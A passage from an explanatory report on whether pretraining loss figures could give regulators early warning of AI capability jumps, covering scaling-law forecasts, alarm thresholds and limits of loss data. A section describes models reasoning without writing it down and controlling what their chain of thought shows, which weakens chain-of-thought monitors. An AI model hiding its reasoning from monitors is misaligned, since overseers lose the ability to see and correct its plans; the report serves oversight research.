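METR dates the break to February 2026, but it identified that date in November, after seeing later models. In mid-May, a regulator with OpenAI's figures would have had losses for GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and perhaps GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz sees the improvement starting with GPT-5.3, but he also notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. The regulator would therefore have seen loss return to a level it had reached once before.

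This would have been hard to tell from another temporary dip. By mid-May, METR's fitted line is only about 0.034 below where the old trend would have put it. GPT-4.5 had been 0.026 to 0.028 below its neighbours, which is almost as far, and o3, which came after it, was back at 0.902. A careful official might have noted the new figures and waited for the next model.

If gw is right, people outside OpenAI already knew that its pretraining had stalled and had heard from Brockman that two years of research were about to produce results. The regulator could have used loss figures to confirm the stall and checked Brockman's claim against the new models' losses, instead of relying on a remark from an executive with a product to promote.

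OpenAI's public capability scores showed no sign of a break in trend. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year, which is close to the usual pace. Anthropic's scores roughly doubled their pace in late 2025, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anyone could see this speedup in the public index without access to internal models or loss data.

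In spring 2026, the losses of OpenAI's released models would have given a regulator a reason to ask about the company's next pretraining run, but only a weak warning. Most of the drop in loss came later that year. To anticipate it, the regulator would have needed figures for models that OpenAI had not yet released. Anthropic's chart shows that unreleased models can be months ahead of released ones. The company had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5.2 in November.

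## How early could loss data give a warning?

Developers forecast a model's final loss before they start the main training run. A regulator that received these forecasts could learn of a large predicted fall in loss before that run began. How much warning this would give depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how fast loss is already falling.

### Forecasting the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet

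To forecast the final loss of a large training run, a developer first chooses the model design, data mix and training method. It trains a range of small models this way, records the final loss of each and fits a scaling law to the results. It may check the law on a few somewhat larger models left out of the fit. Then it extrapolates the law to the large run. According to *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), this was already common practice for leading models, including GPT-4.

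Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the best-known formula in 2022, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, still describe it as the most widely used:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the fit's estimate of the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. With Hoffmann's values of 0.34 and 0.28, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the first term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the second.

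Hoffmann's team used its results to plan a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the constants from 2022, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much compute, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. The formula gives the smaller model a lower loss because the extra data reduces loss by more than the smaller size increases it.

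This contradicted earlier advice. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and his colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and advised developers to increase parameters much faster than data. Those who followed this advice trained their models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues report that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models.

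Hoffmann's constants have also changed. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a plot in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives about 1.97. The two forecasts differ by only 0.04, although the two floors differ by 0.13. A scaling law can therefore predict the next model fairly well and still be a poor guide to how much improvement remains. (None of these values is comparable with OpenAI's 0.76, which comes from different text and different tokens.)

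OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a more ambitious forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate. A regulator could have received the forecast then, months before GPT-4 was finished.

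### How accurate are the forecasts?

Frontier developers rarely publish their forecasts alongside the results, so most recent evidence comes from smaller models. One of the clearest tests, *Predict before you train* (2026), fits a scaling law to small models of particle physics data and then predicts the loss of five larger ones, which used up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. All five predictions were within 1%, and the average error was 0.26%. Text is a different kind of data, so language models may not be as predictable.

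Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to very small language models, with 4 million to 34 million parameters, and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. The results depended heavily on how thoroughly they had tuned the small models. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. They also warn that extrapolating loss compounds small errors. A regulator would therefore want to know how a company had tuned its small runs, as well as the loss it predicted from them.

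A forecast also becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the small runs. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that an uncertain exponent causes this and that uncertainty about the floor adds to it. A company could report a range with its forecast, and a range based on small runs close to the planned size would deserve more trust.

A loss forecast that is off by 1% could miss several months of ordinary progress. At a loss of 0.76, a 1% error is about 0.008. OpenAI took roughly four months to improve by that much at its pace before 2026, but less than three weeks at its pace afterwards. A fall as large as the one in 2026 would still be detectable despite a 1% error.

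Companies can also forecast benchmark scores, which are easier than loss for officials to interpret. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the models they fitted their predictions to, with an average error of about two percentage points. Predicting scores directly from compute worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it to scores, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps.

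But forecasts of scores may not reach as far ahead as forecasts of loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines how often models solve the problems in one benchmark, and finds forecasts useful only when they draw on models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a coding test from models with a thousandth of its compute, so that limit isn't fixed. A company could still forecast loss first, then forecast particular scores as it trained larger test models.

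### When could a company report?

Outside estimates put the largest pretraining runs at three to four months, according to gw. The times below are for a hypothetical company that files its forecast a month before starting a four-month pretraining run. Its staff start using an early version of the model one month after pretraining ends, and the public gets the model two months after that. A real project could be faster or slower.

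| Report | What it adds | Time until staff use the model | Time until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the run | The loss the company expects, while plans can still change | 6 months | 8 months |
| Reading halfway through | Whether the run is going as expected | 3 months | 5 months |
| Final loss | A measurement of the finished base model | 1 month | 3 months |
| Update during post-training | Results of evaluations, but no new pretraining loss | None | 2 months |

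The forecast leaves the most time and requires little extra work from the company, which needs the same information for its own planning. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists other things a company could disclose at this stage, including the expected dates of the run, its compute and the model's expected capabilities. Belfield points out that officials could check these against one another. For example, if a company predicted a large fall in loss but only a modest rise in capability, the regulator could ask why. Evaluators could also reserve staff for the month the model was due, and government cybersecurity teams could start preparing.

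A forecast describes only what the company plans to do, so the company would have to revise its report if it postponed the run, changed the data or stopped early. Training can also turn out differently than expected, which is why Belfield wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises during the run.

Readings during the run would show such surprises, but they are easy to misread. Gradient descent adjusts a model in many steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Developers usually raise the rate at the start and lower it towards the end. Large steps help the model learn quickly but keep it from settling. Smaller steps let it settle, and its loss drops further, sometimes quite suddenly. A regulator that didn't know the schedule could mistake this drop for a breakthrough, or wrongly conclude from a high reading halfway through that the model would be weak.

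The learning-rate schedule also affects forecasts. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of their small runs improved their predictions more than any other refinement, cutting the squared error by 98%. A company should therefore send its planned schedule and expected loss curve with any reading, so that officials can compare the actual curve with the expected one. It could also copy the half-trained model and briefly train the copy while lowering the learning rate. This takes extra compute but gives a better idea of how good the model already is.

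The final loss no longer depends on a forecast or an unfinished schedule. It comes late, though, especially if the main worry is how a company will use the model internally. In the example, the regulator has a month to ask questions before staff start using the model, perhaps to help develop the next one.

Pretraining loss can give no further warning once pretraining ends, even though the model may still improve a lot. Ivanov estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability scores still rise over time about half as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier. Reports during post-training would have to contain evaluation results instead.

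### What would count as an alarm?

The simplest alarm is a fixed loss threshold. If the regulator chose 0.70, the upper end of the range that worries Pachocki, it would question the company about any forecast or measurement at or below that level. Everyone would know the rule in advance. But the alarm would miss a rapid fall from 0.90 to 0.71, and the regulator would have to choose the threshold without knowing what abilities a model will have at that loss.

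The regulator would also have to allow for errors in the forecast. If a company predicts a loss of 0.71 and its forecasts are usually within 2%, the actual loss could be anywhere from about 0.696 to 0.724. A cautious rule would use the lower end of the range and issue a warning before the run if it fell below 0.70. This would cause some false alarms about models that finished above 0.70.

Another possible warning sign is a loss below the forecast. The loss can be at any level, because the concern is that the base model is better than the company expected. The cause may be harmless, such as training for longer than planned or some of the test text getting into the training data. But the company might also have found a method that works much better at large scale than in its small runs.

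Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate a method that helps more at larger scales. A change in a model's design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOPs, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A forecast based on small runs could miss most of the benefit, and the large model would then beat the forecast.

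A company can also make a large advance without beating its forecast. If a new method already works well in small runs, the company will fit a new scaling law to them and correctly predict a much lower loss. The model would then match its forecast, so to notice the advance, the regulator would also have to compare the loss with the previous method's scaling law.

Davidson shows how to turn that comparison into a measure of progress. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, and its scaling law from 2025 shows that the old methods would have needed 10^26 to reach the same loss. The new methods are then about three times as efficient. A regulator could make the same calculation from a company's old scaling law, the new model's loss and the compute used to train it.

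The old fit becomes less useful as methods change. Patel and Han trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, they found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A scaling law from 2019 would forecast a 2025 model very poorly. If the model beat that forecast, it would show only that methods had improved, so companies would have to update their baselines regularly and keep the old ones for comparison.

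Better training data also makes loss harder to interpret. Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores because they thought loss on a fixed text would be misleading when the training data differed. If a company changed its data, its loss on the test text could rise or fall for reasons that had little to do with the model's general ability. Larsen and colleagues raise a similar problem with changes to the training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once. After such a change, the company could train a few small models both ways so that the regulator could separate the effect of the change from real progress.

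The remaining alarm is triggered when loss starts to fall more steeply from one model to the next. It doesn't require an agreed loss level or a forecast, but it requires data from several models, so it is usually the slowest. A regulator could speed it up by adding the forecast loss for the next model to the plot. If that forecast were far below the earlier trend, the regulator would have reason to ask questions months before the model was finished.

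### How a steeper trend shortens the warning

If loss falls at a steady rate s, the time before it reaches an alarm level is

T = (current loss − alarm level)/s

If the current loss is 0.76 and the alarm level is 0.70, loss has to fall by 0.06 to reach the alarm level. The table uses the two rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's models, and the lower and upper ends of METR's estimate of how much faster loss now falls.

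| Rate | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Four times as fast | 0.088 | 8 months |
| METR's main fit for 2026 | 0.156 | 4.6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 0.22 | 3.3 months |

METR's fit uses release dates, so these are the times until a company releases a model with a loss of 0.70. The company would have the model earlier. In the example timeline, pretraining starts seven months before release. At the old rate, a regulator that saw a new release at 0.76 would have about two years before the company began training the model that reached 0.70. At the new rate, that training would have started more than two months before the regulator saw the 0.76 release, and staff would be using the model less than three months after it.

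Loss also falls in jumps, because each new base model replaces the last. gw infers that five to six months separated two of OpenAI's large pretraining efforts in 2026. At a rate of 0.156 a year, loss falls by 0.065 to 0.078 in that time, so a company's loss could fall from 0.76 to below 0.70 with a single new model. OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is almost halfway between 0.76 and 0.70.

All these times depend on the trend continuing, and that assumption can be badly wrong. OpenAI's loss was still about 0.90 at the end of 2025. An official who extrapolated at 0.022 a year would have expected the company to need more than six years to reach 0.76, but it reached that level by November 2026.

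A long plateau in loss may therefore be falsely reassuring. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog of research, or if a loss limit creates the overhang that Larsen and colleagues fear, the loss of finished models will barely change while the potential for a large fall grows. Small test runs could reveal that potential if the new methods already work at that scale, so a regulator would do better to ask for new forecasts during a plateau than to wait for the next model.

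## Can loss show which dangerous capabilities a model will have?

Pretraining loss predicts a model's overall capability fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular dangerous task, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, such as exam questions and maths problems, and even on these, forecasts for single tasks often fail. An important exception is the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, which makes a model harder to monitor and seems to follow loss closely.

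### Models with the same loss often perform alike

The best evidence that loss tracks ability comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions, from trivia and reading comprehension to professional exams. When they plotted the scores against loss, all three models followed the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

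The pattern held for 28 smaller models trained from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion training tokens. Published results for Meta's Llama models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly fell on a single curve too.

On eight of the 12 question sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The four harder sets were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain exam questions in English and Chinese, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. MMLU questions have four answer choices, so accuracy stayed near 25% until that point. The threshold was about the same for all four sets, despite their different languages and formats.

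*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. But size is an unreliable guide to ability. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on MMLU because it had trained on more and better text. Du and colleagues therefore define emergence by loss instead of size. Other researchers suspected that the sudden jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing marking, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues tested this by scoring the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and still found a loss threshold.

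A regulator could conclude from this that loss is a better way to rank models than size, but learning in advance where the thresholds are would be much harder. The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on the four hard sets, so those results alone would have given no reason to expect a threshold at 2.2. Du and colleagues likewise conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability of a model with lower loss.

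They also used the same training text, tokenizer and model design in all their own experiments. A frontier company may change all of these between models, and then two models with the same loss may have different abilities. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other companies' models or other test text.

### OpenAI's levels are weaker evidence

Pachocki's list of abilities puts chain-of-thought reasoning at a loss of about 0.91 and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. The list resembles the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. Pachocki argues that loss matters so much because the many techniques developers use are mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. If he is right, a large fall in loss should improve many abilities at once, including some dangerous ones.

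But the models with the lowest losses in OpenAI's series are also the newest, and OpenAI had more experience of post-training by the time it made them. Any ability that first appeared in 2026 would therefore coincide with a low loss, whatever had caused it. Du and colleagues could partly separate loss from other causes because they had models of different sizes at the same loss. All the models in OpenAI's series with a loss below 0.8 date from 2026, so there are no older models at the same loss to compare them with.

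OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. A base model may need to reach a certain loss before this training works well, as Pachocki says of GPT-4. If so, the loss shows that an ability has become possible, but not when a developer will bring it out.

### Why a lower loss can still give a wrong answer

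Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which prediction breaks down. They studied five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed the compute used to train it. They then repeated this at each step of the calculation that turns probabilities into marks:

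1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm back into an ordinary probability.
3. Ignore everything except the answers on offer, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Mark the model right if the correct answer now has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first step. The second step did not change the ranking of the models. After the third, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the fourth reduced the correlations further.

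The damage begins at the third step because that step is the first to involve the wrong answers. The invented figures below show three models answering the same four-choice question.

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probability of strongest wrong answer | Probability of the other two | Loss on correct answer | Correct answer's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 50% | Right |
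| Medium | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.81 | 38% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 75% | Right |

The loss on the correct answer improves with each increase in model size, but the medium model gets the question wrong. It might have learned a common misconception that the small model never picked up and the large model could overcome. Loss doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. It is the same whether the remaining probability is spread over thousands of implausible continuations or concentrated on a plausible wrong one.

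To predict the mark, a forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers might be achievable. Partial credit alone doesn't solve the problem. They tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the squared difference between each answer's probability and its true value (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and it did not restore the lost correlation.

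These results are compatible with the smooth curves that Du and colleagues found. Du and colleagues averaged over whole sets of questions, so a better model's unexpected right answers could offset its unexpected wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at one question at a time. For dangerous capabilities, the single question may matter more than the average, since an attacker needs to solve one particular problem.

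Schaeffer and colleagues had better information than a regulator would get from a loss curve, and their forecast still deteriorated. They started from the probability of the correct answer to the same question on which they wanted to predict performance, whereas a company's reported loss is an average over a large body of text.

### How often do forecasts for particular tasks work?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a meta-analysis by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, found that scores followed a simple trend as loss fell on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores worsened as models grew, improved and then declined, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

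The data came from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them, as MMLU was for the smaller models that Du and colleagues trained. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how often a frontier developer's forecasts would work. But Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, including a change in the text used to measure loss, could completely alter the trend. This is a problem for regulators because each company chooses its own text for measuring loss.

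Forecasts can be more accurate when researchers design the small training runs for forecasting. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2024) predicts the task scores of two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The researchers trained a "ladder" of much smaller models, using about 1% of the compute of the two targets. They used these models to predict the targets' loss on the correct answers to each task, then used that loss to predict accuracy.

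On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Errors were often larger on tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training. An error of two points would be small enough for most planning, but an error of seven could easily lead a company to misjudge whether its next model will exceed a threshold set by the company or a regulator.

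Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues reported more optimistic results in a 2025 paper. Their direct forecasts from compute were off by only about two points on average. They tested models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. When they kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law.

This finding undercuts the idea that task scores are inherently unpredictable and suggests that some earlier forecasts failed because of the method used. But it supports reporting forecasts more than reporting loss, because the better method doesn't use loss. A regulator persuaded by it would ask companies to forecast scores on named tests and would treat loss as a cross-check. The method still needs small models whose scores have started to rise. If every small model fails a test completely, their scores can't be used to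 predict when larger models will start to improve.

The benchmarks in both the successful and the failed forecasts consist mostly of short questions with known answers, and none involves anything like a cyberattack. Each forecast also covers only one training recipe. These results therefore give little support for a forecast that a company's next model will be able to break into a particular kind of system.

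### A stronger model and a working exploit

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw, for instance to run an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. To build one, a model has to find a flaw, work out how an attacker could reach it, write something that triggers it, get past the system's defences and make the result reliable. A model that is better than its predecessor at most things will probably be better at these steps too, but it may still be unable to build a working exploit.

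Suppose a model must get all ten steps of an attack right and has the same independent chance of success at each. It completes 11% of its attempts if that chance is 80%, 35% if it is 90%, and 60% if it is 95%. A steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Even a model that succeeds 11% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed.

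Loss doesn't show the chance of success at each step, the number of attempts, or whether one step is limiting the model. A model might analyze a flaw correctly but fail because it can't keep track of a long task, and its developer might then fix that with better software around the model.

Loss predicts a broad average much better. In Ivanov's forecasts for open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, base-model loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in capabilities-index scores. But a model can match its predicted index score while being unusually good at one benchmark in the index and unusually bad at another. Part of the accuracy comes from the release date, so loss alone would be less accurate.

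Averaging also hides large improvements on rare kinds of text. Suppose one token in every thousand of a company's test text concerns exploiting software, and the loss on those tokens falls from 1.0 to 0.6. That lowers the overall loss by only 0.0004, a fifth of the tiny difference between o1 and o3. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues found in *Paloma* that the most common strings of text dominate average loss. A model could therefore lower its loss noticeably by getting better at routine code, without getting better at the unusual code that matters for an attack.

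The order in which models learn skills may help somewhat in predicting which dangerous capabilities a model will have. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks how four families of models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, perform during pretraining on simple tasks in areas such as grammar, logic and arithmetic. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. They usually learned tasks that combined several skills after learning the individual skills.

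If hacking skills develop in a similar way, evaluators could test for the component skills during pretraining and get some warning before the full skill appears. A model that can trace how a program uses memory and explain why an input crashes the program may be closer to writing exploits than evaluators would guess from its overall loss. But the tasks in the study were far simpler, and the study's forecasts of untested skills relied on the models' internal representations. Loss curves don't contain that information, so a regulator would need additional access or have to ask the company to run the tests.

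### Would loss on security code or biology text help?

A company could measure loss separately on text from fields that worry regulators. For cybersecurity, the test text might consist of reports of software flaws, the code that fixes them and analyses of past attacks. For biology, it might be recent papers and laboratory protocols. The company could then see a sharp fall in loss on one of these sets even if the average loss across all text barely changed.

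These figures would be most useful when a company changes its training data. If a new model's loss on ordinary code fell from 0.76 to 0.74 while its loss on security code fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the regulator could ask whether the company had added a lot of security material and what it expected the model to do with it. Some developers may also want to remove hazardous biology from the training data. If loss on virology papers stayed high while other losses fell, that would be some evidence that the filter had worked. It wouldn't prove that the model was safe, since a user could still give it the missing papers.

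Ivanov found strong correlations between losses on different kinds of text, so when companies don't change their data much, regulators may learn little more from separate losses for each kind than from a single figure. Loss on a narrow set of security or biology text could behave differently from loss on the broad mixtures Ivanov compared.

Results from Bhagia and colleagues suggest that even a more specific loss would predict performance poorly on some tasks. They measured loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions, which is about as close to a task as loss can get. Their predictions had small errors on four tasks and large errors on four others. Loss on a general collection of security text is further from any particular task, so it would probably be a worse guide.

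Text also leaves out some of the work it describes. A published account of an attack usually describes the approach that worked and seldom the many hours of failed attempts before it, so a model could predict the account well without being able to reach a similar result on its own. In biology, some of the difficulty lies in handling materials and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong, and scientists don't write all of that down. A low loss on protocols would show that a model knows what protocols look like and much of what they contain. It would be weaker evidence that a novice could carry one out with the model's help, which evaluators can test more directly.

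The choice of test text also creates practical problems. Well-known attacks are described all over the internet, so a model may have memorised the descriptions. A regulator could avoid this, as Ivanov did, by using only newer material, such as recently reported flaws. It could also use ordinary professional text instead of working exploits or dangerous protocols, which would need strong protection and might not give a much better measurement.

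None of the studies discussed here compares loss on security or biology text with a model's ability to build exploits or help with pathogens. Researchers could make a start with open-weight models:

1. Measure each base model's loss on general text, ordinary code, recent security text and recent biology text.
2. Test the finished models on realistic security and biology tasks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts.
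3. Fit one forecast that uses only general loss and release date, and another that also uses the specialised losses.
4. Compare the two forecasts on newer models that played no part in the fit.

Regulators would have a good reason to ask for specialised losses if the second forecast were clearly better; otherwise, the extra figures would mostly create work. Either result would leave some doubt about closed frontier models, because their losses may be lower than any in the sample.

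### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Loss may be more useful for predicting how well people can oversee a model. Chain-of-thought monitors can read only what a model writes, so they work best on tasks so hard that the model has to write its reasoning down. If the model can do a task without written steps, it can also plan something harmful without writing the plan where the monitor could read it.

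*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two abilities that make this kind of monitoring harder: solving problems with no written chain of thought, and controlling what the written chain of thought contains, for example by leaving out something a monitor might look for. It reports that models with a lower base-model loss are better at reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, so it probably influenced his view that monitoring will get worse as loss falls.

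A plausible reason for this link is that, during pretraining, a model usually has to predict an answer without writing any working first. If the text reads "37 × 48 =", the model must either remember that the answer is 1,776 or calculate it internally before producing the next token. Pretraining therefore gives a model constant practice at working things out silently, and a lower loss is partly a sign that it has got better at this. A benchmark score, by contrast, usually reflects a finished model that can write at length before answering.

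The effect also persists after post-training, according to draganover (2026). In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collects evidence that the loss of base models correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. In the same post, draganover asks every frontier company to publish, as OpenAI has, the relationship between loss and the model's time horizon without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

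A regulator with that relationship and a company's loss forecast could estimate the time horizon before the training run began. Suppose the company's past models suggest that its next one will manage ten-minute tasks without written reasoning, up from three minutes for the current one. The regulator could ask which of the company's safeguards depend on reading chains of thought and what will replace them, even without knowing whether the model will be good at hacking or biology. The company would have several months to prepare an answer.

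Evidence from outside the companies suggests that the problem is already growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and it reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also reports that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. These results fit what Wang and colleagues found, but they don't establish that falling loss is the cause.

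Loss would miss some changes that make models harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues found that some changes in model design also improve silent reasoning. draganover points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets the model do more computation without writing anything, so predictions based on loss and silent reasoning in older models could underestimate what a new design can do. A company would have to report such design changes along with its loss.

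A model's control over its written reasoning has different causes. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. They also call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not. Much of this training happens after the company has measured the final pretraining loss, so a model could become much harder to monitor without any change in its reported loss.

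## What does pretraining loss miss about later training?

A developer measures pretraining loss on the base model, so nothing it does to the model afterwards can change the figure. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tool use can make the finished model much more capable, but a regulator that received only loss data would see none of these gains.

### Why the figure stays the same

A developer could measure loss again after reinforcement learning, but the result would be misleading. Pretraining teaches a model to match whatever people wrote, including their mistakes, while reinforcement learning teaches it to produce outputs that score well. If a forum post gives a wrong answer to a maths problem, the finished model may put most of its probability on the right answer, which raises its loss on that post. A model can therefore get worse at predicting text while it gets better at the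 tasks people want done.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure reasoning at run time, because it only measures how well the model predicts existing text. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Suppose reinforcement learning teaches a model to check its work and fix half of its mistakes, which raises its chance of getting each step right from 90% to 95%. Its chance of completing a ten-step task then rises from 35% to 60%, even though the base model and its pretraining loss are the same.

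Tools add abilities that the base model may lack. A model that can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in one go can get the answer by running a line of code. An agent can search for information it never learned, or read an error message and try again. Better software around the model can improve these abilities without further training.

### Same loss, different scores

Kaplan illustrates the problem with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores below.

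| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, pretraining loss fell by only 0.002 while the AECI score rose by 22 points. The best score on the public index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so if AECI uses roughly the same scale, the gain is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

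Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much pretraining would have had to improve to produce the same 22-point gain. Neither model reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, gaining 22 points would have required a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI's released models didn't reach until 2026. This figure is only illustrative because it assumes a straight-line relationship based on two models.

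Suppose a regulator had set an alarm at a loss of 0.89 at the start of 2025. The alarm would have gone off for GPT-4.5 in February but not for o3 in April, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. An alarm for unusually steep falls in loss would also have missed o3, because o3's loss was higher than GPT-4.5's. Kaplan similarly argues that a cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

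In a passage that Faisal quotes, he concludes that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, but not the most. A regulator could therefore treat a low loss as a reason to look more closely, but shouldn't treat a high or unchanged loss as a reason to look less closely.

AECI is Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic chose these examples to make an argument, but the public index shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to put more into reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist traces this acceleration to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time, so a regulator watching only loss would have missed the acceleration.

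nostalgebraist also suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration, in late 2025, may have had the same cause. That case is less clear because Anthropic's loss also fell between early 2025 and spring 2026, so better pretraining could have contributed.

### How much does post-training depend on the base model?

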